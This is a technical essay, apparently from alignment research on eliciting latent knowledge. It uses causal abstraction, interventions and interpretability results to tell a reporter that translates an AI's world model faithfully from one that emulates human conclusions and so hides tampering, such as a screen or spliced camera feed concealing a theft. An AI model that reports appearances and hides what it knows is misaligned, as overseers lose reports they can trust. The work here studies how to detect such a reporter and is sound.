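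Beckers and Halpern show the same effect of overlap in a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The coarse model has one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. An intervention on the pixels can set both counts together, but none amounts to setting one count and leaving the other free.

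The scene-reading map respects disjointness because it assigns D' and K to the diamond and C' to the image, so it can fail only on the equation.

In a real network, a concept is often spread over many neurons that also serve other concepts, so requiring disjoint cells of neurons would be too strict. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a lossless change of variables before sorting the variables into cells. In one of their examples, a small model computes whether two inputs are both 1, but stores them as coordinates on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each stored number mixes the two. Rotating the axes back gives one variable per input, and each can have its own cell. No lossless change of variables can make the feed-reading map meet the requirement, because its D and C are always equal, while two human variables with separate cells can take any combination of values.

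The other conditions do not imply that an abstraction splits into cells. Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if it uses the derived ω and every human intervention has a fine-grained counterpart. They conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction splits into cells, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that do not.

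Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter notion than constructive abstraction, called mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares the overall results of interventions, while mechanism-level abstraction also requires each individual human mechanism to match some combination of the AI model's mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard, and they see no consensus about which definition suits which situation.

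### Measuring the mismatch

People's models of the world are rarely exact, so a test that demanded perfect agreement would reject nearly every map, including good translations. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no equation with a number that measures how closely it holds. Its main example is a coarse climate model of El Niño, which an earlier study had derived from detailed data on wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. The model's predictions were informative but only roughly right.

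To measure the mismatch, we first choose a distance between human states. For each allowed intervention, we follow both routes from matching background conditions and average the distance between the states they reach. The mismatch is the largest of these averages. The two models describe background conditions differently, so we pair the conditions in the way that minimizes the mismatch while preserving both models' probabilities. A mismatch of zero means the abstraction is exact.

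For the translating map in the vault, let the distance be 1 if two human states differ in any variable and 0 if they are the same. The human model has a single background condition, whether there is a diamond, and "no diamond" has probability 0.098. Only one case in the AI model has that probability, an empty vault with no screen, so the pairing has no freedom. The results are:

| Intervention | Average distance between the two routes |
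|---|---|
| None | 0.002 |
| do(D' = 1) | 0 |
| do(D' = 0) | 0.02 |

No other intervention on D', C' or H' gives more than 0.02, so this is the mismatch, ten times what the undisturbed cases suggest.

The mismatch depends on the choice of distance. Beckers and colleagues leave that choice to the user, since one researcher may care about errors in a variable that another ignores. If the distance counts only the result of an inspection, the translating map's mismatch falls to 0.002. Removing the diamond then causes no disagreement, because both models predict that an inspection will find nothing.

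The worst case can also be too harsh. When a thermostat is set to 70°F, a heater could in principle reach that average by superheating one corner of the room and leaving the rest freezing, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a second measure that weights the fine-grained ways of carrying out a human intervention by how likely they are. Geiger and colleagues go further and let the user choose a probability distribution over all interventions and a statistic, such as the mean, to summarise the results.

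The choice of statistic matters even in arithmetic. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the fine model adds two whole numbers and the coarse model handles only multiples of ten. Adding 17 and 25 and then rounding down gives 40, while rounding down first gives 10 + 20 = 30. The two results differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and agree otherwise. The mean mismatch is therefore 4.5, and the worst is 10.

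Averaging the mismatch over likely interventions seems a poor way to judge a reporter. Tampering is rare, so a map could misreport every theft behind a screen and still have a tiny average mismatch. The worst-case mismatch would reveal such errors, and so would an average that deliberately gives tampering a large weight.

### Commuting with human inference or with time

A map can also commute with operations other than interventions. Two requirements of this kind look similar but are much weaker for this purpose. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* (Jenner, 2022) describes both in a general account of what makes a mental model useful.

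The account begins with a robot that has to catch a ball. Its mental model might track only whether it has caught the ball yet, but that is little help in predicting whether it will have caught it a second later. If the model tracks the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, then (ignoring air) it can predict the future values of everything it tracks. A good mental model therefore commutes with time, meaning that letting the world run for a moment and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then running the model. An empty model meets this condition trivially because it tracks nothing, and is ruled out only because the robot needs to know whether it has caught the ball.

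Jenner then looks for a diagram that would pick out the right map from an AI's mental model to a human one. Let a(w) be the AI's picture of a world state w, and h(w) the picture that a person would form of it. An obvious first attempt is to require

τ(a(w)) = h(w) for every w

This condition, commuting with human inference, is the definition of an emulating map, so a map that meets it can never correct the person's mistakes.

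A proposal by Scott Viteri, as Jenner reports it, drops the person's picture of the world and keeps only the two models and the passage of time. If F' moves the AI model forward by one step and F does the same for the human model, the requirement is

τ(F'(s')) = F(τ(s')) for every AI state s'

This formula does not refer to what a person would infer from the footage, so it does not build in errors of inference. Its weakness is that the map can describe an invented world that is easy to predict under the human model. In an extreme case, suppose people expect a diamond that nobody touches to stay where it is. A map that ignores the AI's state and always reports an untouched diamond on its pedestal then commutes perfectly with time, even if the real diamond is gone, because the report never changes and the human model predicts no change.

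The interventional criterion rejects this constant map. The human model includes do(D = 0), the removal of the diamond, so some fine-grained intervention must correspond to it. After that intervention, the human model gives D = 0, but the map still gives D = 1.

Jenner considers a different repair, which ties the map to the real world by choosing τ so that people who start from τ's description make good predictions about what happens next. This is close to imitative generalization, discussed by Christiano and colleagues, in which people use machine-learned knowledge to improve their own predictions. For hidden thefts, a false report can lead to better predictions, which is also the drawback of rewarding a reporter for being useful to a person. Jenner doubts that simple extensions of these diagrams will define the translating map, and suspects that some important structure is still missing.

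## How intervening on a hidden variable exposes an emulating map

Christiano suggested a commuting requirement in 2021, in the same notes that set out the maps c and c∗. He wanted it to distinguish the two maps in the case of the cat and the hacked camera. REAL' is the AI state with a real cat, FAKE' is the AI state with a hacked camera, and REAL and FAKE are the matching human states.

We can't tell which map is correct from these two states alone, but we might be able to from the states around them. The states near REAL' include ones in which the cat sits a little further to the left. The states near FAKE' include ones with slightly different hacks, some of them clumsy enough for a viewer to notice. The map c sends neighbouring states to neighbouring states. The map c∗ doesn't always do this, because it sends FAKE' to REAL but sends a state with a slightly clumsier hack to somewhere near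 FAKE.

A proposal by Sam Marks, which won a prize from the Alignment Research Center, uses the same jump. A robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage never shows it moving. A translating reporter gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while an emulating reporter answers that the diamond is gone for the first nine and safe for the tenth. One could penalise such jumps, but only with a way to measure how little the world has changed between two cases. Distance between the predictor's internal states is an unreliable measure. If a predictor described the world in sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" would barely alter the sentence but would greatly change the world it described, so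 the translating map would jump too.

Christiano also doubted that continuity was the right property. He replaced closeness with changes that people can describe in words, such as "suppose the camera rotated a little bit to the left". Call such a change t. Let f' be the function that applies t to an AI state, and f the function that applies it to a human state. He wanted to learn all three functions together, subject to

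c(f'(t, s')) = f(t, c(s'))

This is the two-routes condition applied to one state at a time instead of to a distribution. The shared label t serves as the intervention map because it determines which change in the human model corresponds to which change in the AI model.

In the vault example, let t be "something makes the image show a diamond, whatever the vault contains", and start with an empty vault and no screen. The translating map describes this state as "no diamond, no image". Applying t to that description in the human model gives "no diamond, image". Raising the screen in the AI model and then translating gives the same result. An emulating map starts with the same description, because the camera still shows the vault accurately. But after the screen is raised, it gives "diamond, image", which differs from the result of applying t in the human model.

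Christiano found the approach appealing but could not make anything like it work. People can supply f, which acts on their own model, but f' acts on the AI's latent states, and it is very hard to learn such a transformation except by carrying it over from the human model through c∗. Suppose t is "the cat leaves the room" and the AI state is FAKE'. Carrying t over would mean reading FAKE' as REAL, removing the cat in the human model, and choosing some AI state whose footage shows an empty room. In that state, the hacker may have just switched to a video of an empty room. Building f' this way guarantees that c∗ passes the test.

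Some transformations of latent states can now be learned in small models. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They recorded how the hidden state changed when they varied one component of an object's velocity, and found that a patch confined to four directions could reproduce the effect. After they applied the patch once, the network followed the altered course for twelve steps without further input. Edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity, which check that an edit changes its target and little else.

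The network's observations were noisy readings of every position and velocity, and a simulator supplied the correct outcome of each edit. The experiment therefore shows how to learn f' for changes that are visible in the observations. It does not resolve Christiano's difficulty, which concerns changes that the observations hide.

### The argument, premise by premise

An argument from causes and effects does without any measure of closeness:

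1. The evidence is an effect of the latent variable. The camera shows a diamond because there is one in the vault.
2. Changing an effect from outside leaves its cause alone.
3. An emulating map reads the cause off the effect.
4. Therefore, when someone changes the evidence and nothing else, an emulating map changes its answer about the latent variable, although it should not.

The "should not" comes from the human model. A person who knows someone spliced a picture into the feed does not treat the picture as evidence about the diamond. An emulating map copies the conclusions people draw from evidence but departs from their beliefs about tampering with it.

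A weather example from Friedl and colleagues has the same structure. An AI answers questions about the weather using a station's readings, and the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". Formally, the jam is an intervention on the reading that doesn't affect the wind. If the AI learns of the jam and its reward depends on the actual weather, it stops repeating the reading and relies instead on how windy the place usually is or on the other measurements. An AI that simulates a reader who trusts the station would keep answering "no wind".

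Premise 1 does not hold for all evidence, so the argument applies only to evidence downstream of the latent variable. The emulating reporter that Christiano and colleagues describe uses the action sequence as well as the footage, and the actions are among the causes of what happens to the diamond. If the owner thinks the diamond is safe because the system has locked the door, unlocking the door should change the reporter's answer.

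Premise 2 follows from the definition of an intervention, but only for a single moment, because effects can feed back over a longer period. If someone splices in a picture of an empty pedestal, guards may rush to the vault and move the diamond. The test must therefore compare the two models' claims about the diamond at the time of the change, or treat the diamond now and the diamond later as separate variables. The edit must also directly change only the image, so a screen used to make it must not knock the diamond off its pedestal as it goes up.

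Premise 3 is the weakest. Christiano and colleagues give it some support when they discuss reporters that rely on the predicted video. They imagine a robber who steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. A translating reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft takes place. An emulating reporter can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will be visible. But the scene-reading map is a counterexample, because it computes its answer from the causes of the image without using the image itself. Whether an intervention exposes such a map depends on which variable the intervention changes.

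### The vault under intervention

To run the test on the vault, we hold the intervention map fixed. Splicing a picture of the diamond into the feed, do(C' = 1), counts as do(C = 1). So does raising the screen, do(K = 1), because it also makes the image show a diamond whatever the vault contains. Blanking the feed counts as do(C = 0), and putting the diamond in or taking it out counts as setting D. The table gives the probability that a diamond is present, according to the human model and according to each map:

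| Change in the AI model | Counts as | Human model | Translating map | Feed-reading map | Scene-reading map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| do(C' = 1) | do(C = 1) | 0.902 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.902 |
| do(C' = 0) | do(C = 0) | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.902 |
| do(K = 1) | do(C = 1) | 0.902 | 0.900 | 1 | 1 |
| do(D' = 1) | do(D = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(D' = 0) | do(D = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
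| do(D' = 0, K = 1) | do(D = 0, C = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the feed exposes the feed-reading map but not the scene-reading map, which matches the human model slightly better than the translating map does. Someone who tested only the feed, the variable people know best, would therefore prefer an emulating map.

Raising the screen exposes both emulating maps, because they then report a diamond every time, while the human model assigns a diamond probability 0.902. The scene-reading map cannot avoid this mismatch, because raising the screen produces only states that also occur naturally (a screen with a diamond behind it, or a screen with nothing behind it). On such states, an emulating map must by definition give the answer a person would give. Editing the feed can produce states that never occur naturally, such as an image of a diamond with neither diamond nor screen, and emulating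 maps can differ on those.

Natural states can expose a map that passed every observational test. In the AI model, K has no causes, so raising the screen gives the same distribution as selecting the recorded cases in which a screen was up. The tests differ in the human answer used for comparison. In an observational test, it is what a person would conclude on seeing the image, while in the interventional test it is what the human model predicts under do(C = 1), when the image is not evidence of anything. The interventional test's ability to expose the map therefore comes more from the decision to count the screen as a forced image than from the physical act of raising it.

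Removing the diamond does little to separate the maps. The image normally disappears with the diamond, so a map that reads the evidence still gives the right answer. The emulating maps err only if a screen is up, which has probability 0.02. The translating map loses even this small advantage if we compare complete human states, including the image and the inspection. It gives an image without a diamond 2 per cent of the time, and the emulating maps equally often give a diamond that an inspection fails to find. The human model rules out both states, so the total variation distance from its prediction is 0.02 for all three maps.

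Combining the two changes works best. Removing the diamond and raising the screen puts the AI model in the vault's version of FAKE'. The human model handles this case correctly because do(D = 0, C = 1) overrides its mistaken mechanism for the image. The translating map matches the human model exactly, and both emulating maps are wrong every time. Raising the screen alone exposes an emulating map only as often as the vault is empty. If the vault were empty one time in a thousand, the discrepancy would be about 0.001, too small to distinguish from the human model's own errors. The combined change avoids this problem but requires knowing which of the AI's variables represents the diamond, which is much of what the map is meant to establish.

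### What the success depends on

The intervention map has to be fixed before anyone sees how the candidate maps perform. If raising the screen counted as doing nothing, the human model would predict a diamond and its image together with probability 0.902, and neither with probability 0.098. On those two variables, the translating map is at a distance of 0.1 from this prediction and the emulating maps are at 0.098, so the emulating maps do slightly better. An emulating map does better still if raising the screen may count as putting a diamond in the vault. A reporter that chooses the interventions itself could exploit the same freedom.

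Fixing the intervention map takes more than writing down a list once, because the list has to follow the AI's variables wherever the network stores them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that rearranging the coordinates inside each block, and then moving coordinates to new positions, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. The guarantee holds only if the record of which block belongs to which concept moves with them. Transformations that mix blocks can break an abstraction. In the paper's example, one of two yes-or-no variables is replaced with the exclusive or of both, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Setting the original variable to 0 then requires making the new variable a copy of the other one, instead of setting it to a constant.

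The same change of coordinates would make the vault test favor the emulating maps over the translating map. Suppose the network stores K, together with a number that is 1 if exactly one of D' and K is 1. An engineer who overwrites K with 1 and leaves the other number unchanged raises the screen, but also flips D' in every case where the screen was down. The probability of a diamond falls from 0.9 to 0.116. The translating map correctly gives 0.116, but it scores poorly because the human model still predicts 0.902 under do(C = 1). The emulating maps give 1, which is much closer to 0.902.

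The tested set must also contain an intervention that separates the latent variable from its evidence. If it contains only the undisturbed case and the two changes to the diamond, the three maps are equally far from the human model's complete predictions in each case, at distances of 0.002, 0 and 0.02 respectively. Adding changes to the feed eliminates only the feed-reading map. To also eliminate the scene-reading map, the set must include an intervention at least as far upstream as the variables that map reads, which here means intervening on the screen. The test also needs some tolerance, because even the translating map differs from the human prediction by 0.002 when the screen goes up. Any tolerance between 0.002 and 0.098 on the probability of a diamond gives the right result for that intervention.

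Finally, the AI model has to represent the hidden variable, and a predictor that forecasts only footage might not. If it doesn't, no map can read the diamond's state from the predictor, and nobody can change that state there. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be when the question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Tracking D' would help a predictor that also had to forecast inspections.

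### Finding interventions that nobody has listed

In the vault example, we know that K is the screen. In a real network, people would have to find a variable they have no name for and then decide how to interpret a change to it.

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn a coarse causal model directly from fine-grained data, without an expert to propose one. They assume that a small number of factors carry all the influence among the fine-grained variables. To identify the factors, they also assume that each one has "anchors": variables that influence it and no other factor, and variables that it alone influences. Nobody has to know the anchors in advance. Each learned factor is a natural place to intervene, but it has no human label, so it might represent the diamond, the screen, or something people have no word for.

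Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, start from the labels instead. The investigator lists the answers that a variable can produce and states a rule for what should happen when two prompts exchange its value. In a multiple-choice task, for example, the answers are the four option labels, and the rule is that the first prompt takes over the position of the second prompt's answer. Training then searches for a small subspace of the network's activations that has this effect when exchanged between prompts. The method needs no correct answers because it takes its targets from the network's own output, including its mistakes. After additional training for control, the method produced the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of held-out cases.

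For the vault, this strength is also a limit, because the method finds whatever part of the network changes the answers about the diamond. If those answers come from an emulating reporter, the method may well find the part that represents the image or the scene in front of the lens. That part would be useful for tampering with the evidence, but labeling it "the diamond" would make the test treat emulation as translation.

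Another approach is to let the candidate maps indicate which interventions to try. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, do this for causal models that fit the same observations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep every candidate that fits the data so far.
2. Find an intervention on which two of the candidates disagree, by default the cheapest. The cost is a weighted count of the variables that it changes from their actual values.
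3. Carry it out on the real system, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Stop when no intervention below a chosen cost separates any of the survivors.

If the truth was among the candidates at the start, every remaining candidate then agrees with it on all permitted interventions up to that cost. Observational data cannot guarantee this. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns only from observations, the worst-case expected error on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. More observations do not remove this error if some configurations never occur naturally.

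One test of the procedure used image classifiers. Their training images showed three handwritten digits, and the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. After an edit to a single digit, however, their output differed from the shape-based label in 26 per cent of cases, the same rate as for labels based purely on colour. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to.

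In the vault, the cost limit determines whether a search can tell the translating map from the scene-reading map. With a diamond in place and no screen, blanking the feed separates the feed-reading map from the other two, but no change to a single variable separates the translating map from the scene-reading map. Raising the screen leaves both reporting a diamond, and removing the diamond leaves both reporting none. Only doing both at once separates them. A search limited to single changes would correctly certify that the two maps agree on all of them, but would miss this difference. Searching further can be slow because deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given cost is NP-complete, and the known methods can take exponentially long on large models. The problem becomes tractable if one limits how many variables an intervention may change.

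Two further obstacles arise when the candidates are maps to human concepts. First, the guarantee fails if no candidate is correct, so a search among only emulating maps would end with an emulating map. A related failure occurred in the classifier experiments, where some networks bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. Certificates that covered changes to that unit could then be wrong without warning, and twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of the wrong ones. Second, a classifier's output shows which description of the classifier is right, but nothing in the AI model's output shows which map has described the diamond correctly. Disagreement between maps can suggest that the screen is worth raising, but the human model is still needed to determine which map is right, and using it requires someone to know what raising the screen counts as.

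Paired runs could supply part of that knowledge. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save a simulator's complete state and run it forward twice, once with an action and once without, so that any difference between the runs is an effect of the action. One of their tests used four objects that influence each other in a ring, and three nuisance variables that only correlated with the action during training. A model trained to let the action enter at a single variable picked a nuisance variable in every test case. Training on the immediate differences between paired runs raised its accuracy at finding the directly affected object to 99.95 per cent. Prediction error had not revealed the problem, and the model that predicted best had no representation of where the action entered.

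Such runs require a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, and time steps short enough that the effect has not yet spread. An AI's world model is software, so copying its state is much easier than resetting a real vault. Finding the affected object also requires a representation with separate parts for separate objects, which an AI's model may not have.

For the screen, however, we can compare variables that both models share. Starting from an empty vault, we run the AI model once with the screen down and once with it up. The image changes, but the inspection result does not. The human model predicts the same for do(C = 1), which supports counting the screen as a change to the image. This evidence depends on having a second sign of the diamond, here the inspection result, that the screen does not affect. If the AI model predicts only the camera feed, the two runs show only that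 an image of a diamond has appeared, which would also happen if someone had put a diamond in the vault.

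## Emulating maps that still commute

In the vault tests so far, people decided in advance what each change to the AI model counts as. In a constructive abstraction, the map determines this, because setting all the variables in a cell counts as setting the human variable that the map computes from them. This lets an emulating map commute exactly with every intervention in the test, while the translating map does not.

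### An exact abstraction that emulates

To prove this, we shrink the human model to two variables. A diamond is present (D = 1) with probability 0.902, and the image always shows whether it is there (C = D). The AI model stays as it was, with C' = max(D', K). The scene-reading map gives D the cell {D', K} with the function max, and gives C the cell {C'}, whose value it copies. The cells do not overlap, and every human value has at least one fine-grained counterpart. Only four kinds of intervention set whole cells:

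| Change in the AI model | Counts as | Mapped result from the AI model | Result in the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | D = C, both 1 with probability 0.902 | the same |
| do(D' = d, K = k) | do(D = max(d, k)) | D = C = max(d, k) | the same |
| do(C' = c) | do(C = c) | C = c, and D = 1 with probability 0.902 | the same |
| do(D' = d, K = k, C' = c) | do(D = max(d, k), C = c) | D = max(d, k), C = c | the same |

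The two routes agree in every row, so the human model is an exact constructive abstraction of the AI model under an emulating map. Zaghw and colleagues define this abstraction for deterministic models, without probabilities, and the proof also works for these. We pair each AI background, consisting of a diamond value d and a screen value k, with the human background D = max(d, k). Every row then holds for each pair of backgrounds. The AI backgrounds paired with each value of D also have the same total probability as that value (0.902 and 0.098).

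The translating map assigns the cell {D'} to D and leaves K unassigned. It is not exact because, under do(D' = 0), the image still shows a diamond with probability 0.02, which is impossible in the human model.

Removing only the diamond doesn't test the emulating map, because it changes just one of the two variables in the map's cell and so has no human counterpart. Removing a "diamond" in the emulating map's sense requires taking out the real one and lowering the screen. Putting up a screen in an empty vault, do(D' = 0, K = 1), is one of three ways to put a "diamond" in.

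A stricter rule would keep the intervention map that Beckers and Halpern derive from τ, and would test every fine-grained change that this map gives a counterpart. Under this rule, do(D' = 0) counts as doing nothing, because it leaves max(D', K) free to be 0 or 1. Yet it lowers the probability of a "diamond" from 0.902 to 0.02, so the emulating map has a mismatch of 0.882. The translating map has a larger mismatch of 1, because removing the diamond and raising the screen now counts as do(D = 0), but the image always shows a diamond afterwards.

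The emulating map changes the meaning of "diamond" to whatever looks like a diamond through the lens. Under that meaning, the belief that the image shows diamonds whenever they are there is always true. The translating map uses the word for actual diamonds, and the belief is then false two times in a thousand. A criterion that measures agreement with human beliefs therefore gives the emulating map a better score.

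### An effect that the screen leaves alone

With the inspection restored, H = D in the human model, H' = D' in the AI model, and both maps read H from H'. The emulating map fails every time under the intervention do(D' = 0, K = 1). It maps this intervention to do(D = 1), so the human model predicts that a hand will find the diamond, but in the AI model the hand finds nothing.

It fails because three settings of its cell count as D = 1: a diamond alone, a diamond behind a screen, and a screen alone. Under the abstract invariance condition in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), two values may safely share a group if all downstream mechanisms respond to them in the same way. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) imposes this condition on every pair of fine-grained settings with the same coarse description, under every background condition. The camera responds in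 the same way to all three settings, but the inspection does not, so grouping them violates the condition.

The translating map is still inexact, since the image can outlast the diamond, but its worst mismatch is 0.02, while the emulating map's is 1. Any tolerance between those figures correctly separates the two maps. This result depends on using the worst mismatch, though. Only 0.002/0.902 of the occasions on which the emulating map reports a diamond involve a screen and an empty vault, so if we weight the three ways of carrying out do(D = 1) by how often they occur naturally, its mismatch shrinks to about 0.0022, and it again scores better than the translating map.

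Suppose next that the thief leaves a glass replica on the pedestal. Let K stand for the replica, which passes for a diamond by touch as well as on camera, so that H' = max(D', K). Setting the cell {D', K} now makes the image and the inspection both equal to max(D', K), and forcing the image or the inspection does not change the cell. Both results match the human model's predictions, so the emulating map is again exact. The translating map fails as before, but now on two effects, because after do(D' = 0) there is a 2 per cent chance that the image and the inspection both indicate a diamond.

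The pattern is general. Let x be a setting of the cell that a map uses for the diamond, and m(x) the value the map gives to D. Suppose each effect i depends only on that cell, through the mechanism gᵢ in the AI model, and only on D in the human model, through fᵢ. Setting the cell to x then commutes exactly when

gᵢ(x) = fᵢ(m(x)) for every effect i

An emulating map is wrong at forged settings, where m(x) = 1 but there is no diamond. It still passes if every effect in the human model matches what a real diamond would have produced at those settings, but a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

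The human model must contain such an effect and have its mechanism right, so enlarging the human model can reverse the test's result. The AI model must also represent the effect, and the two models must share it, meaning that the map may not choose what to read it from. If the emulating map could read H from a second camera instead of from the hand, a screen that blocked both lenses would fake everything the test checks. The AI model only has to predict what a hand would find in the vault, so nobody has to open it.

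A known cause of the diamond's absence is much less useful than a known effect for telling the two maps apart. Suppose the two-variable human model also includes a theft, T, which removes the diamond in both models. After do(T' = 1), the screen may still be up. The emulating map then reports a diamond 2 per cent of the time, which violates the human belief that thefts remove diamonds. The translating map equally often reports that the image shows a diamond when none is there, which violates the human belief that cameras show what is there. Each map is off by 0.02, and if every thief put up a screen, each would be off by 1. The criterion penalises both violations equally, regardless of which belief is wrong.

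### Aligning any network with any algorithm

The vault's emulating map is a tame one, made of two variables and a maximum. In a neural network there are far more maps to choose from, because a lossless change of coordinates may come first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when nothing limits that change of coordinates, which they call the alignment map. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network:

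- The network has at most countably many possible inputs. This holds for text, and for images made of pixels.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some setting of the neurons leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in a suitable order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task, and so agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

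The abstraction is slightly weakened because it covers only interventions that set a variable to a value that some input, or some earlier intervention of the same kind, would have produced. Researchers who study real networks normally test only these interventions.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time:

1. Choose new coordinates in which every single coordinate takes a different value for every state the layer can reach before anyone intervenes on it. Such coordinates exist because countably many inputs and interventions lead to only countably many states, while a real number can take uncountably many values.
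2. Each coordinate now contains everything there is to know about the input. Some function of one coordinate therefore gives the right value for any variable in the algorithm.
3. Overwriting one coordinate with its value from another input creates a combination that the network never produces by itself. So far the alignment map says nothing about such combinations. Send each of them back to some state of the neurons from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires.
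4. Go on to the next layer.

The trick is in step 3, where the map computes the algorithm's answer and then selects a network state that produces it. The map is a lookup table, and the network contributes little more than the ability to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

The theorem means that if a human model of the vault predicts the right outputs, some map will make it commute, whatever hidden variables the model places between its inputs and outputs. Those variables could represent diamonds, appearances of diamonds, or pure inventions.

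The existence of such a map does not mean that training can find one, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find one by training. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, takes the values that supposedly encode some variable, and inserts them into a run on another input. The accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to name Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. If the inserted value comes from a sentence with the other order, the algorithm answers "Kristi", and the case counts as a success if the network does too.

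Small language models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, yet a flexible non-linear map could align the algorithm with them. On language models with random weights, the accuracy reached 100 per cent. The second task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind, both matched or both mismatched. The most complex map exceeded 80 per cent on a small network with random weights. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so these experiments show that a map can align an algorithm with a network even in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

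Alignment failed for one algorithm for the second task, which copies the first object into an inner variable. No map achieved accuracy much above 50 per cent, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. Additional experiments suggested that the network contained the information but the alignment map was too small to use it.

This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly, and there is good evidence that some networks do this. But if we allow arbitrary maps, a successful map is not evidence that the network encodes the concept. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

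### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can mislead too, although they had seemed the safe choice. Their method uses two directions in a network's activation space. Moving along the steering direction changes the output predictably. The discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature, which the network need not use for that output. A linear map can link these directions so that swapping the feature's value between two inputs also moves the activations along the steering direction. The feature, which the paper calls a parasite feature, then appears to control the output.

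Suppose a language model correctly follows singular subjects with "is" and plural ones with "are", and we add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But if we choose a coordinate at 45 degrees between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb, swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can change the verb, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

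The paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists if there is a steering direction, there is a discriminative direction, and the inputs are well enough separated. Inputs that share the feature must lie close together along the discriminative direction relative to their distance from the point where the output flips. Otherwise, a swap between two of them, which should change nothing, might flip the output. An appendix proves a similar result for rotations, the most common type of linear map, under stricter conditions.

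The researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the activations and then applied a general linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of the subject appear to govern the number of the verb. This result is harmless because no speaker of English follows that rule and nobody would believe it. A second result is less harmless because it concerns a hypothesis that a published benchmark had treated as plausible, that Llama 3.1 8B might keep an inner record of whether to carry a one when it adds 27 and 64. Rotations had failed to find this record. The more flexible map succeeded in the sense that inserting "no carry" from another sum changed the answer from 91 to 81.

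Two checks showed that this was a parasite. The researchers first deleted the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, little more than when two random dimensions were deleted, so its accuracy hardly depended on them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The researchers then moved inputs to points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. For a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, each sentence already lay in the region that produces its own verb. For the carry, the inputs differed along one diagonal, but the outputs changed along the other.

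The vault's emulating map would pass both checks. Deleting D' and K from the AI model would ruin its forecasts of the image, because max(D', K) determines the image. Each state of the scene also already lies in the region that produces its image. Unlike a parasite feature, which describes the network falsely, the emulating map describes the network correctly but attaches the wrong human word to what it describes.

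### Simpler maps and separate cells

Restricting the map is the obvious response to these results, and it works against lookup tables. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy on the name task only once the language model had finished training. This is roughly how a test of whether the model had learned the task should behave.

The vault's emulating map satisfies any such restriction. It needs no change of coordinates, so it passes with the identity map, the least flexible of the maps that Sutter and colleagues tried. The only computation it adds is a maximum of two variables inside one cell. Allowing only one variable per cell would forbid that maximum, but a predictor that forecasts footage may well compute how the scene looks before it computes the image. If it stores the result in a variable A' = max(D', K), with C' = A', the emulating map can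 set D = A'. This map is just as simple as D = D' and is still exact in the two-variable human model.

Requiring separate cells excludes the feed-reading map but not the scene-reading one. The requirement can even work against translation, depending on how the network stores its variables. An example is the network discussed earlier that stores K together with a second number, R, which is 1 if exactly one of D' and K is 1. The result by Zaghw and colleagues implies that the emulating map remains valid, since the recoding is entirely within one of its cells. Its function also stays the same, because max(K, R) equals max(D', K).

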